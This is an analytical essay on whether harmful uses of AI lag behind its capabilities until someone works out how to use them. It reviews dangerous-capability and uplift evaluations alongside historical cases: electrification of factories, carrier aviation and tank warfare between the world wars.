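# Do dangerous uses of AI lag behind capabilities until someone works out how to use them?

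## How a capability becomes a dangerous use

A technology can be capable of harm for years before anyone uses it effectively to cause that harm. Historians of war and industry have recorded many such delays, and researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether AI models can already do dangerous things that nobody has thought to ask them to do. The answer depends on what holds a dangerous use back. People may not have had the idea, or they may have had it for a long time but lack the skill, the equipment or the wish to carry it out.

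The musket is a fairly clear example of a capability held back by a missing idea. By the 1550s European armies had muskets that could pierce plate armour at a hundred metres, but the guns were slow to reload and armies kept their tight squares of pikemen. In the 1590s the Dutch drew up their troops in long lines, so that one rank fired while the others stepped back to reload. This made the fire nearly continuous without a faster gun. Krepinevich treats this as a change of tactics in *Cavalry to Computer*, his 1994 essay on revolutions in warfare in The National Interest.

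Cannon took even longer to matter, for a different reason. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later, and it took almost another century before besiegers could regularly batter a city into surrender. Gunners already knew that a cannon might knock down a wall, but they needed better equipment. By the 1420s they had longer barrels, cheaper iron that cut the cost of a gun by about a third, and powder in grains, which was stronger and cheaper to use. The two delays look alike on the surface because in each case the tool existed before the use.

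### Capability, idea, complement and lag

A capability is what a technology can do when someone uses it competently, whether or not anyone has done so yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a survey by more than a hundred experts, adds that a capability holds only "in specific conditions". For an AI model, those conditions include elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out the model's best performance.

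An operational concept ("the idea" for short) is a workable idea of how to combine tools, people and steps to reach a particular end. The term comes from military planning. Hundley's *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a 1999 RAND study of military innovation, uses it for how a force employs a new system to accomplish some task. An operational concept is more than a hunch that something might be possible. An officer who wanted muskets to fire faster had one only once he could say how the ranks should move.

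A complement is something else a use depends on, such as a payment system, a supply chain, a trained organisation or another technology. In Hundley's account, the intercontinental nuclear missile needed long-range rockets, light fusion warheads and accurate inertial guidance, and two of the three would not have been enough.

The lag is the time between a capability becoming available and its first effective use for a given purpose. It can differ greatly from one purpose to another, as it did for the machine gun. According to Hundley, the essential technology was complete by the 1870s. British troops used Gatling guns to decisive effect against the Zulu army at Ulundi in 1879, but machine guns did not transform war between European armies until September 1914, when German troops firing from dug-in positions stopped the Allied advance at the river Aisne. The lag was therefore a few years for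 colonial war and about forty for war in Europe.

### Five conditions for an effective harmful use

Causing harm with a technology requires five things: the technical capability, the idea, the complements, the skill and the motive. Skill is the knowledge and practice of the people who carry out the plan. The Dutch lines, for instance, took considerable drill, although a musketeer needed far less training than an archer. Motive is a reason to act that outweighs the cost and the risk, and it includes having an occasion to act.

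A long lag therefore does not establish that the idea was missing, which is only one of several possible explanations. The machine gun's forty-year lag in Europe may have been a failure of imagination. Many British and French generals doubted the weapon's value in a European war up to 1914, and in 1876 the American general George Custer left four Gatling guns in garrison before the Little Bighorn because he saw no tactical use for them. But Krepinevich also notes that the great powers of Europe fought no large war among themselves between 1871 and 1914, so their armies had no chance to prove the weapon in one. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the lag came from the generals' doubts or from the lack of such a war.

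Krepinevich makes a strong case that ideas matter in general. He counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century and finds that the major armies all acquired the new technologies fairly quickly. Those that gained little from them had typically failed to create new operational concepts and build new organisations. This is good evidence about large armies, but it applies less well to criminals or terrorists. The states in his sample already had complements such as money and professional staff, and their rivals gave them a motive, so ideas and organisation were almost all that was left to explain which states succeeded. His finding also combines the new concept with the organisation needed to use it. These are separate conditions, because a trained organisation is a complement and an army can have the right concept without the units to carry it out.

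The conditions also affect one another. Hundley describes innovation as a chain that runs from a new technology to a device, then to a system, an operational concept, and finally the doctrine and forces that put the concept into practice. The chain can break at any link. He says unmet military challenges drive invention at every step, and cites unpublished RAND work from 1995 which found that a conceptual breakthrough is unlikely without such a challenge. If that is right, people may not have thought of a dangerous use because nobody has had a pressing reason to look for it. A group with a new grievance, or a new way to profit, might find it quickly.

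Musheno gives a similar list of needs for AI in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), describing a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder that reaches part of the way to it. The rungs include expertise, money, materials, access and personnel. An AI model can add some of them, by writing code or finding out why an experiment failed, but not others. It may explain how to enrich uranium, but it does not supply the centrifuges. A state programme and a novice with the same model are therefore at very different distances from the gate. The comparison helps explain the role of complements and skill, but it is less useful for explaining the role of the idea, because it assumes that someone has already identified the harmful outcome.

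### Five dates

To find out which condition was missing in a particular case, one can try to date five events.

| Event | What counts as evidence of it | What a long wait for it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability available | A competent user could have done the task with the tools of the day | The lag starts here |
| Use first described | Someone sets out how to do it, in a manual, an article, a novel or a private plan | Nobody had the idea, or those who had it kept it secret |
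| First attempt | Someone tries it in earnest | Motive was weak, or people knew that a complement was lacking |
| First effective use | An attempt achieves its end | Skill or complements fell short, or the idea was flawed |
| Widespread imitation | Unconnected groups do it routinely | The use was costly, hard to learn or little known |

If the tools had been available for years and a use follows soon after someone first describes it, the missing element was probably the idea. Something else caused the delay if the first success comes decades after the description.

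The idea for a use can also come before the capability. Airmen worked out the concept of strategic bombardment, the destruction of an enemy's homeland from the air, in the 1920s and 1930s. In Hundley's judgement, the aircraft and weapons of the time were too weak to bring about the revolution the airmen expected, and it came only with nuclear weapons, intercontinental bombers and missiles between the 1940s and the 1960s.

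Some of the dates are also less reliable than others. An abandoned plan is less likely to leave a record than a successful attack, so the idea for a use may be older than its earliest known description. Even after a description was published, the people with a motive to act on it may not have heard of it.

### How developers test for dangerous uses

AI developers and governments try to find dangerous capabilities before anyone exploits them, and they usually begin with a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders early access to AI for computer security, recommends that a threat model cover how feasible and costly the misuse would be, what the likely attackers want and can do, and concrete scenarios. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk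 Management*, finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit. He proposes that they state six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and the time available. These attributes thoroughly cover the attacker's skill and other resources, but they don't include whether the attacker has thought of the attack.

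A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform tasks that the testers think matter for serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible route to harm, and uses it to set a capability threshold. This is the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. The developer then measures the model on proxy tasks. For example, a tester can check whether the model passes a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen, because it would be unethical to test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with the model's help.

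Other proxy tasks are more practical. Testers may have the model attempt part of an attack using an agentic framework, which is software that lets it plan, use tools, read the results and try again with little human direction. A low score supports the argument that the model is too weak to need special safeguards. Most large developers' published safety policies commit them to adding those safeguards if the score passes the threshold.

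An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with AI and without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out to standardise the randomised form, in which volunteers are randomly assigned to get the AI system or not, so that a difference between the groups can be put down to the AI and not to the kind of person who likes using it. Organisations disagree about what "uplift" covers. Researchers at RAND have used the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means changes from one version of a model to the next.

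The measured uplift from AI depends on who takes part and what they have to do, so a gain among novices on a short exercise may be a poor guide to the gain among experts on a long one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that uplift was hard to measure without a scenario describing the actor, the actor's motivation and the resources available.

Someone must choose a use to test before running an evaluation or an uplift study. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) write in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the people who build a benchmark identify a hazard when they pick a capability to measure. A broad test of programming skill partly avoids this choice, but someone still has to say what harm the skill could be used for.

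Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Several research teams had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A separate industry count fell sharply after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also raise the possibility, from an argument by the computer scientist Cormac Herley, that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, the research teams measured the wrong skill. The evidence is thin, since it rests on counts of reported attacks over a short period, and they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. Still,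 it was hard to choose the right skill to test even though phishing was already a well-known threat.

What delays dangerous uses therefore matters to the people who design these tests. If attackers mostly lack skill or complements, the designers already know which harmful uses to test for, and they need to measure whether AI supplies what is missing. If attackers mostly lack ideas, a model can pass every test and still be capable of a harmful use that nobody thought to test for.

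### Two conclusions from a lag

Some people see a lag as time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can see what bad actors will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Zhang cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Toner's buffer is the delay between one group's access and another's, not between a capability and its first use, but the same reasoning applies to any delay before a harm arrives. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more work on helping society adapt, alongside efforts to restrict what the models can do.

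Others think a lag lets danger build up unnoticed. A capability that nobody has learned to exploit causes no incidents, so defenders have little reason to spend money guarding against it, while the technology improves and spreads to more people. A single discovery could then let many people exploit it at once. Shah and colleagues think large, sudden jumps in general AI capabilities are rare, but they describe one way something similar could happen. If someone outside a lab found a new elicitation technique that greatly improved models already on sale, users everywhere would suddenly gain abilities that no safety test had covered.

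## Electric motors in factories

American manufacturers began running machinery on electric motors in about 1883, but their productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists at the time wondered why businesses had bought so many computers and gained so little productivity from them. David replied that factories had been just as slow to profit from the dynamo, which generates electric current. According to a History News Network article that repeats his dates, light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

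People now cite the same history to predict that AI will take decades to change the economy. It may also help predict how long misuse takes to develop, although criminals face different obstacles from factory owners.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, uses engineering journals and the proceedings of technical societies to reconstruct the change to electric motors. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power from these to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran up through holes in the ceilings to the other floors. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were working, and one broken shaft could stop an entire room.

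Manufacturers first used electricity to turn the shafts that steam engines had turned. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, and some owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts, so the factory floor stayed the same even though the mill could now draw cheap power from a dam upriver.

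In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed splitting up the shafting so that each group of machines had its own short shaft and motor. General Electric did this on a large scale at its works in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting. Under this system, called group drive, a manager could stop one department while the others kept running. The short shafts could also point in any direction, which allowed the Keating Wheel Company, a bicycle maker, to build a factory with six wings in 1897. Within each shop, however, the machines still had to line up under a shaft.

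Unit drive removed the shafts. Each machine had its own motor and needed only a wire, so managers could place machines in the order in which the work passed through them. With no belts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the building, and workers could carry portable power tools to a large workpiece. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and cheaper. Steam factories had stacked several floors around a central engine. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how unit drive let firms build on a single storey, with materials moving through the plant in a line.

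Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the share of factory machinery, measured by horsepower, that ran on electric motors:

| Year | Electric share | Usual arrangement of the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | One large motor turning the old line shafts |
| 1899 | 5% | Line shafts, with group drive spreading |
| 1909 | 25% | Group drive |
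| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive in most new installations |

The percentages come from census returns, but how factories arranged their motors is less certain because nobody counted the arrangements at the time. Devine infers from technical debates, machine tool design and electricity supply that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

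The productivity gain came at about the same time. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. David and Wright use a broader measure, output relative to labour and capital together, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

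Electricity was probably not the only cause of the rise in factory productivity. The First World War and the laws that followed it ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong new reason to save labour, and they chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other. They also find that the industries that electrified most had the largest gains in output per unit of capital, which is harder to explain by wages alone.

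### Why unit drive took so long

Factories lacked the idea of giving every machine its own motor for a few years at most. In 1895 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that some engineers already held what he called the "extreme view" that every tool should have one. A few manufacturers were using this arrangement, known as unit drive, before 1900. By 1901 Crocker had summarised reports from factories whose output had risen by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These figures were public, though they came from enthusiasts, some of whom sold motors. Unit drive still took another twenty years to become the usual method.

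The idea may deserve more weight than this. Devine says that "a fundamental change in viewpoint" came before and alongside the new uses of electricity. In the early 1890s most manufacturers thought of electricity as a way to bring power to the factory, and they judged a motor by the coal it saved. That was a poor test because, although group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. The large gains came from rearranging the work, and an owner who looked only at the coal bill would have missed them. An engineer's paper at a technical meeting also fell short of a workable plan for a particular mill. The general idea was available by 1895, but many of the people who could have used it had probably not understood it.

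David and Wright attribute most of the delay to sunk capital. A factory built around shafts and steam still worked, and scrapping it was rarely worth the money. Electric companies found it easier to sell to firms putting up new buildings than to firms with their own generators. But sunk capital can't be the whole explanation. By Devine's figures, the capital in American manufacturing more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so firms were building and equipping a lot of new plant, and much of it still used group drive.

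One reason is that complementary technologies arrived late. In 1901 toolmakers still built most of their machines to be driven by a belt, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current motors, but their speed was hard to vary. This mattered less once factories had more specialised machines that each ran within a narrow range of speeds. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

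The price of power is harder to assess. Steam remained cheaper than electricity for large plants in the early 1890s. ETHW's *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, an account on an engineering-history wiki, argues that where steam was already established, electric drive could compete only by doing something that steam could not easily do. Power from the utilities became much cheaper after 1914, and between 1909 and 1919 factories went from generating most of the electricity for their motors to buying most of it. Yet power was such a small part of total costs that its price should not have deterred an owner who expected 20% more output. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. The utilities probably mattered more because they supplied small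 firms that could not afford a generating plant.

Skill was also scarce. Fitting motors to machines raised output only if someone planned the work around them. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them free of charge, which suggests that its customers could not have managed alone.

Most of the forty years between the first motors and the productivity boom passed after engineers had publicly described the idea. Existing factories, unsuitable machine tools, limited electricity and a shortage of people who could reorganise a plant explain the delay better than a lack of imagination does.

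### How long other technologies took to spread

Electricity did not spread unusually slowly. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. Use of a technology tends to grow quickly soon after it reaches a country and then more slowly, so they estimated each arrival date from the shape of the growth curve. The method is rough, and around a third of the results were too implausible or imprecise to use, but the differences between technologies are too large for these problems to explain. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

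In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They find an average lag of 41 years overall, with a drop from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented since 2000.

These lags measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not to its wide use. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) shows that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Similarly, factories in the 1890s had electric motors in the basement but had changed little on the floors above.

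The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases a theory of national power on this distinction. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries pull ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere. Ding explains success mainly by education, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, as well as a few brilliant inventors. He bases the theory on only three industrial revolutions, but the history of unit drive fits it well. Detroit Edison's visiting engineers did the kind of work he thinks decides the outcome.

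### Whether AI will spread as slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Methods can improve in months, but adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working, and a better model does little to speed that up. A hospital has to learn where a system fails, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and retrain its staff. It can learn much of this only by using the system on real patients, and mistakes can harm them, so it has good reason to go slowly.

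The electrification of factories strongly supports the view that a technology's economic effects depend on reorganisation as well as technical improvement. Good motors were on sale by the 1890s, but a mill owner also needed a new building and a foreman who knew how to run it, and better motors alone would not have provided either. If AI is similar, its economic effects will depend on thousands of separate reorganisations, each with its own obstacles.

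Survey data from 2025 support both sides. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that just over half of working-age American adults were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, about a fifth of adults used personal computers three years after IBM launched its first model in 1981. But in the same surveys, AI use accounted for under 6% of working hours. A US Census Bureau survey of businesses found that only about one firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025.

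People have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity, but mostly by fitting it into their existing work. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since an employee who drafts emails with a chatbot has changed their way of working about as little as a mill that put a motor on its old shaft. Reorganising work around AI could still be quicker than reorganising factories around electricity was, because firms already own the computers and networks that AI runs on and have less to build. AI can also do some of the reorganising, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Working hours become a poor measure of use once an AI agent can carry on for hours after a short instruction.

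### Criminals and factory owners

Much of what slowed electrification in factories does not apply to criminals. A fraudster has no old plant to write off and no regulator to satisfy. Criminals are most like the small manufacturers who had once rented shaft power along with their floor space. These manufacturers could not afford a generating plant, but utilities let them buy electricity as they needed it. AI companies sell access to their models in much the same way, so a small group can use an expensive technology without building it.

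Criminals also lack help that manufacturers had. No supplier will send an engineer to adapt a model for fraud, and a supplier that notices the fraud may close the account. Criminals can't advertise openly for skilled staff. They also have reason to keep successful methods secret, whereas electrical engineers compared results in public for decades, which made it easier for firms to copy one another. Most criminals have less money and training than a manufacturing company, so uses that require either may be harder for them to adopt.

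Mistakes matter more in some crimes than in others. Adoption is slow in Narayanan and Kapoor's hospital largely because people there are cautious about errors. Someone who sends out a million fraudulent messages loses almost nothing when most of them fail, and can improve the method by trial and error. A group planning a single physical attack may be caught after its first mistake, so unreliable advice from an AI model should hold it back much more. Slow diffusion is therefore little reassurance about cheap crimes that can be repeated, but more about complicated attacks that allow only one attempt.

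Some criminals, like mill owners, have existing investments to protect. A gang that earns a steady income from a familiar method, and has people trained to carry it out, may see no reason to change. Armies resemble mill owners even more closely because they have existing units and equipment.

The largest difference between factory electrification and AI misuse is that national productivity rises only when many firms have reorganised, while a single capable group can cause serious harm. A few manufacturers were running each machine on its own motor before 1900, some twenty years before the method became common, but this did not show up in the productivity figures of the time. Statistics on AI adoption can miss early misuse in the same way, because they describe typical firms and workers. The date of the first effective misuse depends on the fastest attackers, some of whom were already using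 AI agents to break into computers in 2025.

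## Aircraft carriers and tanks between the world wars

Armies and navies have old equipment and habits to protect, as mill owners did, but they also have rivals, so historians can compare forces that had the same weapon at the same time and got very different results from it. Studies of military innovation often compare the American, British and Japanese navies, which all had aircraft carriers in the 1920s, or the British, French and German armies, which all had tanks by the late 1930s.

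### Aircraft on USS Langley

The US Navy made its first carrier, USS Langley, by building a flight deck over an old coal ship, and commissioned it in 1922. Captain Joseph Reeves took over the fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925 and found that Langley had never had more than six planes in the air at once. According to Wildenberg (2005), in *Midway*, it could keep sixteen up by February 1926, only four months later, and twenty-two a year after that. Wildenberg also reports that Langley left San Diego in April 1928 with forty-two planes aboard, thirty-six of them on the flight deck. That last total counts planes carried, which may be more than could fly together, and it came after an overhaul that enlarged the deck.

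Landing was the main bottleneck. The Americans had copied a British routine in which the deck had to be empty before a plane could land, so each plane had to stop, roll onto a lift and go below before the next one came in. Langley was especially slow because it had no proper hangar, so cranes had to move every plane after the lift lowered it. The ship could also carry only as many planes as would fit below.

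Reeves's crews began leaving the planes on deck. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes the new routine, and *Carrier Operations Part 3* (2025), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains who did each job. A plane came in over the stern, and its tail hook caught one of the wires across the deck. A sailor in a green shirt freed the hook. The plane then moved forward to a "deck park" near the bow, and the crew raised a wire-rope barrier behind it to stop any plane that missed the wires from hitting the parked aircraft. Men in purple refuelled the parked planes while mechanics in brown prepared them for the next flight. Once every plane had landed, the crew moved them all back to the stern to leave room for take-off.

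According to Naval Gazing, the time between landings fell from three and a half minutes to ninety seconds or less. Landing sixteen planes would take 56 minutes at the old rate and at most 24 at the new one. But the barrier usually damaged any plane that ran into it, breaking some propellers.

These changes required only simple new equipment and no better aircraft. The gain came mostly from doing the work in a different order and practising it, so Langley had mainly lacked the idea and, almost as much, the skill. Before joining Langley, Reeves had run the tactics department at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where officers fought imaginary battles under detailed rules. Van Tol (1997) explains in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* that these games had convinced Reeves that a carrier's striking power depended on how many planes it could get into the air, so he arrived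 wanting to raise that number.

### Why the British did not find the same routine

The Royal Navy had more experience with carriers than anyone and had run into the same limit. In trials in 1920, its carrier Eagle could keep only six planes in the air at once. British designers tried to solve the problem by changing the ship's design. They gave their next carriers a second hangar and a small extra flight deck at the front, so that planes could take off from two levels. Wildenberg calls this a failed innovation. Japan, which probably got the arrangement from British advisers, built two large carriers with several flight decks and had to rebuild both with single decks in the mid-1930s.

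British crews, meanwhile, still sent each plane below before the next one landed. Naval Gazing (2024) puts the American interval between landings in the interwar years at about thirty seconds, even shorter than the figure for Langley. The Japanese also stored and prepared their planes in the hangar. On the eve of the Second World War, a typical Japanese carrier had 63 aircraft and a typical American one had 72.

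The idea was missing in Britain partly because naval officers had little reason or opportunity to look for it. In 1918 the government had moved naval aviation into the new Royal Air Force (RAF), and most of the officers who had experimented with attacks from carriers went with it. The RAF wanted to spend its money on long-range bombers and opposed any increase in the number of planes a carrier could hold. Van Tol points out that the Royal Navy felt little pressure to find room for more aircraft because it could not expect to get them. The navy was also short of money and could not replace its early carriers, so its officers drew their lessons from ships with built-in limits.

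### An idea that waited for aircraft, and a problem that waited for an idea

The idea that a carrier's planes could sink ships and bomb targets on land was much older than the deck park. Between 1915 and 1917, Henry Mustin, who ran the US Navy's flying school, described carrier aircraft as a striking force. But in the 1920s naval aircraft could not carry a bomb big enough to sink a major warship, and a pilot who attacked with a torpedo was unlikely to survive. Engines and airframes improved quickly in the 1930s. According to Hone and colleagues, a torpedo plane designed in 1934 could carry a 1,000-pound weapon for 700 miles, while one designed in 1939 could carry 1,600 pounds for 1,200 miles.

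American officers used the wait to practice. In January 1929 the carrier Saratoga launched 83 planes in a mock raid on the Panama Canal, and in later exercises the carrier that struck first repeatedly won. Even so, van Tol dates the mature concept, carriers as an independent force against ships and land targets, to 1944. The deck park took about three years from Langley's first flights, and the carrier strike force took more than twenty-five years from Mustin's first proposals. These two lags had different causes, which a historian would miss by dating only the carrier and its victory in the Pacific.

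The angled flight deck is an even clearer case of a missing idea. By September 1945 Lewis Boddington, a British engineer, knew that jets would have to land with their engines near full power, so carriers would need to separate the landing area from the planes parked ahead of it. Nobody found a good way to do this for six years. On 7 August 1951 Captain Dennis Cambell was looking at a model of a carrier when he thought of turning the landing area about ten degrees to port. A plane that missed the arresting wires could then fly off the side and try again. Almost nobody reacted when he showed a sketch to a meeting that afternoon, but Boddington stayed behind to study it.

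The British first tested the idea by painting an angled path on an ordinary deck. The US Navy had a converted carrier, Antietam, by mid-December 1952, sixteen months after Cambell had the idea. Development was fast once someone had thought of it, because the Americans already had the ships, money and trained crews, as well as an urgent problem that it solved. James Small, an American naval engineer at the time, later said it was too bad that none of his colleagues had seen it first.

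### Tanks from 1916 to the British trials

The British first used tanks on the Somme in September 1916. They had fewer than fifty, and many broke down. At Cambrai in November 1917 they attacked with nearly five hundred, supported by aircraft. According to Krepinevich's essay in The National Interest, the tanks broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. This success surprised the British commanders, who had no plan for exploiting the gap. The tanks were also unreliable, and wireless sets had too short a range to direct a moving battle. The Germans counter-attacked ten days later and recovered much of the ground.

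By 1918 J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer in the British Tank Corps, had written a plan for fast tanks to drive through the front and attack the enemy's headquarters, so that the armies at the front would collapse without orders. The British Army tested a version of the idea on Salisbury Plain in 1927. Its Experimental Mechanised Force combined tanks with armoured cars, motorised infantry, artillery and engineers, and it outmanoeuvred larger conventional forces in exercises. The army disbanded it after the following year's trials. In 1931 a British tank brigade manoeuvred on orders sent by radio.

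German officers followed this work closely. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own tanks, so the officers read British books and journals and ran a small secret tank school in the Soviet Union. Germany formed its first three armoured (panzer) divisions in 1935, years after the central ideas had been published, mostly in English.

Krepinevich says that Britain led at first in mechanised warfare but quickly lost its lead. The British Army already had the idea, but it also had an empire to garrison and a small budget, and until early 1939 the government did not plan to send a large army to fight in Europe. Germany's generals expected a European war, and they were rebuilding an army from almost nothing, so they had fewer old units to preserve.

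### France in May 1940

When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks and France had more than 3,000 on the same front. The best French tanks, the Char B1 bis and the Somua S35, had good guns and thicker armour than most of their opponents. About three in five German tanks were small Panzer Is and IIs, armed with machine guns or a light cannon. France still lost the campaign in six weeks. The two armies differed most in how they equipped, organised and commanded their tank units.

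| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Most tanks had at least a receiver | Many tanks had none, and crews used flags or followed their leader |
| Turret crew | Three men in the newer medium tanks, so the commander could watch the battle | Usually one man, who had to command, load and fire |
| Concentration | All in ten panzer divisions | About half in separate battalions attached to the infantry |
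| Combined arms | Tanks trained with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers | A few similar divisions, some only months old |
| Command | Officers near the front chose how to carry out their orders | Officers planned battles in timed stages and controlled them from the rear |

Seven of the ten panzer divisions drove through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the river Meuse. At Sedan on 13 May, German aircraft bombed the French positions for most of the day. Infantry and engineers then crossed in rubber boats, and the tanks followed over a bridge. A French armoured division reached the area the next day in time to counter-attack, but the general in charge scattered its tanks to block roads. German units reached the English Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

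Several historians disagree with the common view that this proved Germany alone understood the tank. Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German military historian, argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany had no settled doctrine of lightning war in 1940. Senior generals thought the plan reckless and repeatedly ordered the tanks to stop, but commanders such as Heinz Guderian found ways round them. For days the columns sat in huge traffic jams in the Ardennes, where a determined air attack might have wrecked them.

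The French high command also made the disastrous choice to send its best mobile forces, including an army that had been its main reserve, into Belgium and the Netherlands, and to leave weaker divisions to hold the Meuse near Sedan. Ernest May, an American historian, stresses this error in *Strange Victory* and blames French leaders for failing to work out from their intelligence where the attack would come. Germany had at first planned its main attack through Belgium, where the French expected it, but changed the plan after a plane carrying secret papers came down there in January 1940.

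The fighting near Hannut in Belgium from 12 to 14 May supports these historians' view. Two French mechanised divisions met two panzer divisions there and delayed them much as the French had intended, so some French officers knew how to use tanks together. The Germans probably broke through because of how the French had deployed their forces. The French could not recover because German organisation made the attack too fast for them to move reserves in time. The campaign is good evidence that armies with equal equipment can get different results, but not that France lacked the idea of using tanks together.

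### Four theories of military change

Krepinevich's theory is the broadest that scholars have drawn from these cases. He writes in The National Interest that a military revolution requires new technology, new military systems, new concepts and new organisation, and that none of the four is enough alone. This fits both carriers and tanks, but it mostly lists requirements rather than explaining who will combine them first.

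The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that armed forces change in peacetime when respected senior officers back a new way of fighting and create a route to promotion for the younger officers who practise it. This takes about a generation because the younger officers have to rise through the ranks. US naval aviation fits this account well. Admiral William Moffett ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, and a 1925 law reserved command of carriers for aviators. In Britain, by contrast, an officer who wanted to fly joined the RAF, where success depended on believing in the bomber.

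Rosen also valued war games as a way to study a kind of war that nobody had yet fought. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, credits the Newport games with an enormous and perhaps decisive part in turning a battleship fleet into a carrier fleet. According to a talk published by the Hoover Institution, students in every game played on two opposing sides and tried to outthink each other. But Van Tol found no record of Newport gaming the use of many carriers together in the 1930s. Japan was the first to group its carriers into a single striking force, in April 1941.

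In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads to fewer countries when it requires more money and more organisational capital. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The money required depends on the cost of each unit and on whether the technology also has civilian uses that bring the price down. Organisational capital is the ability to absorb a large change in how people work, and he thinks it is greater in organisations that experiment, define their purpose broadly and are not too old. Carriers required a great deal of both, so very few navies ever built an effective carrier force.

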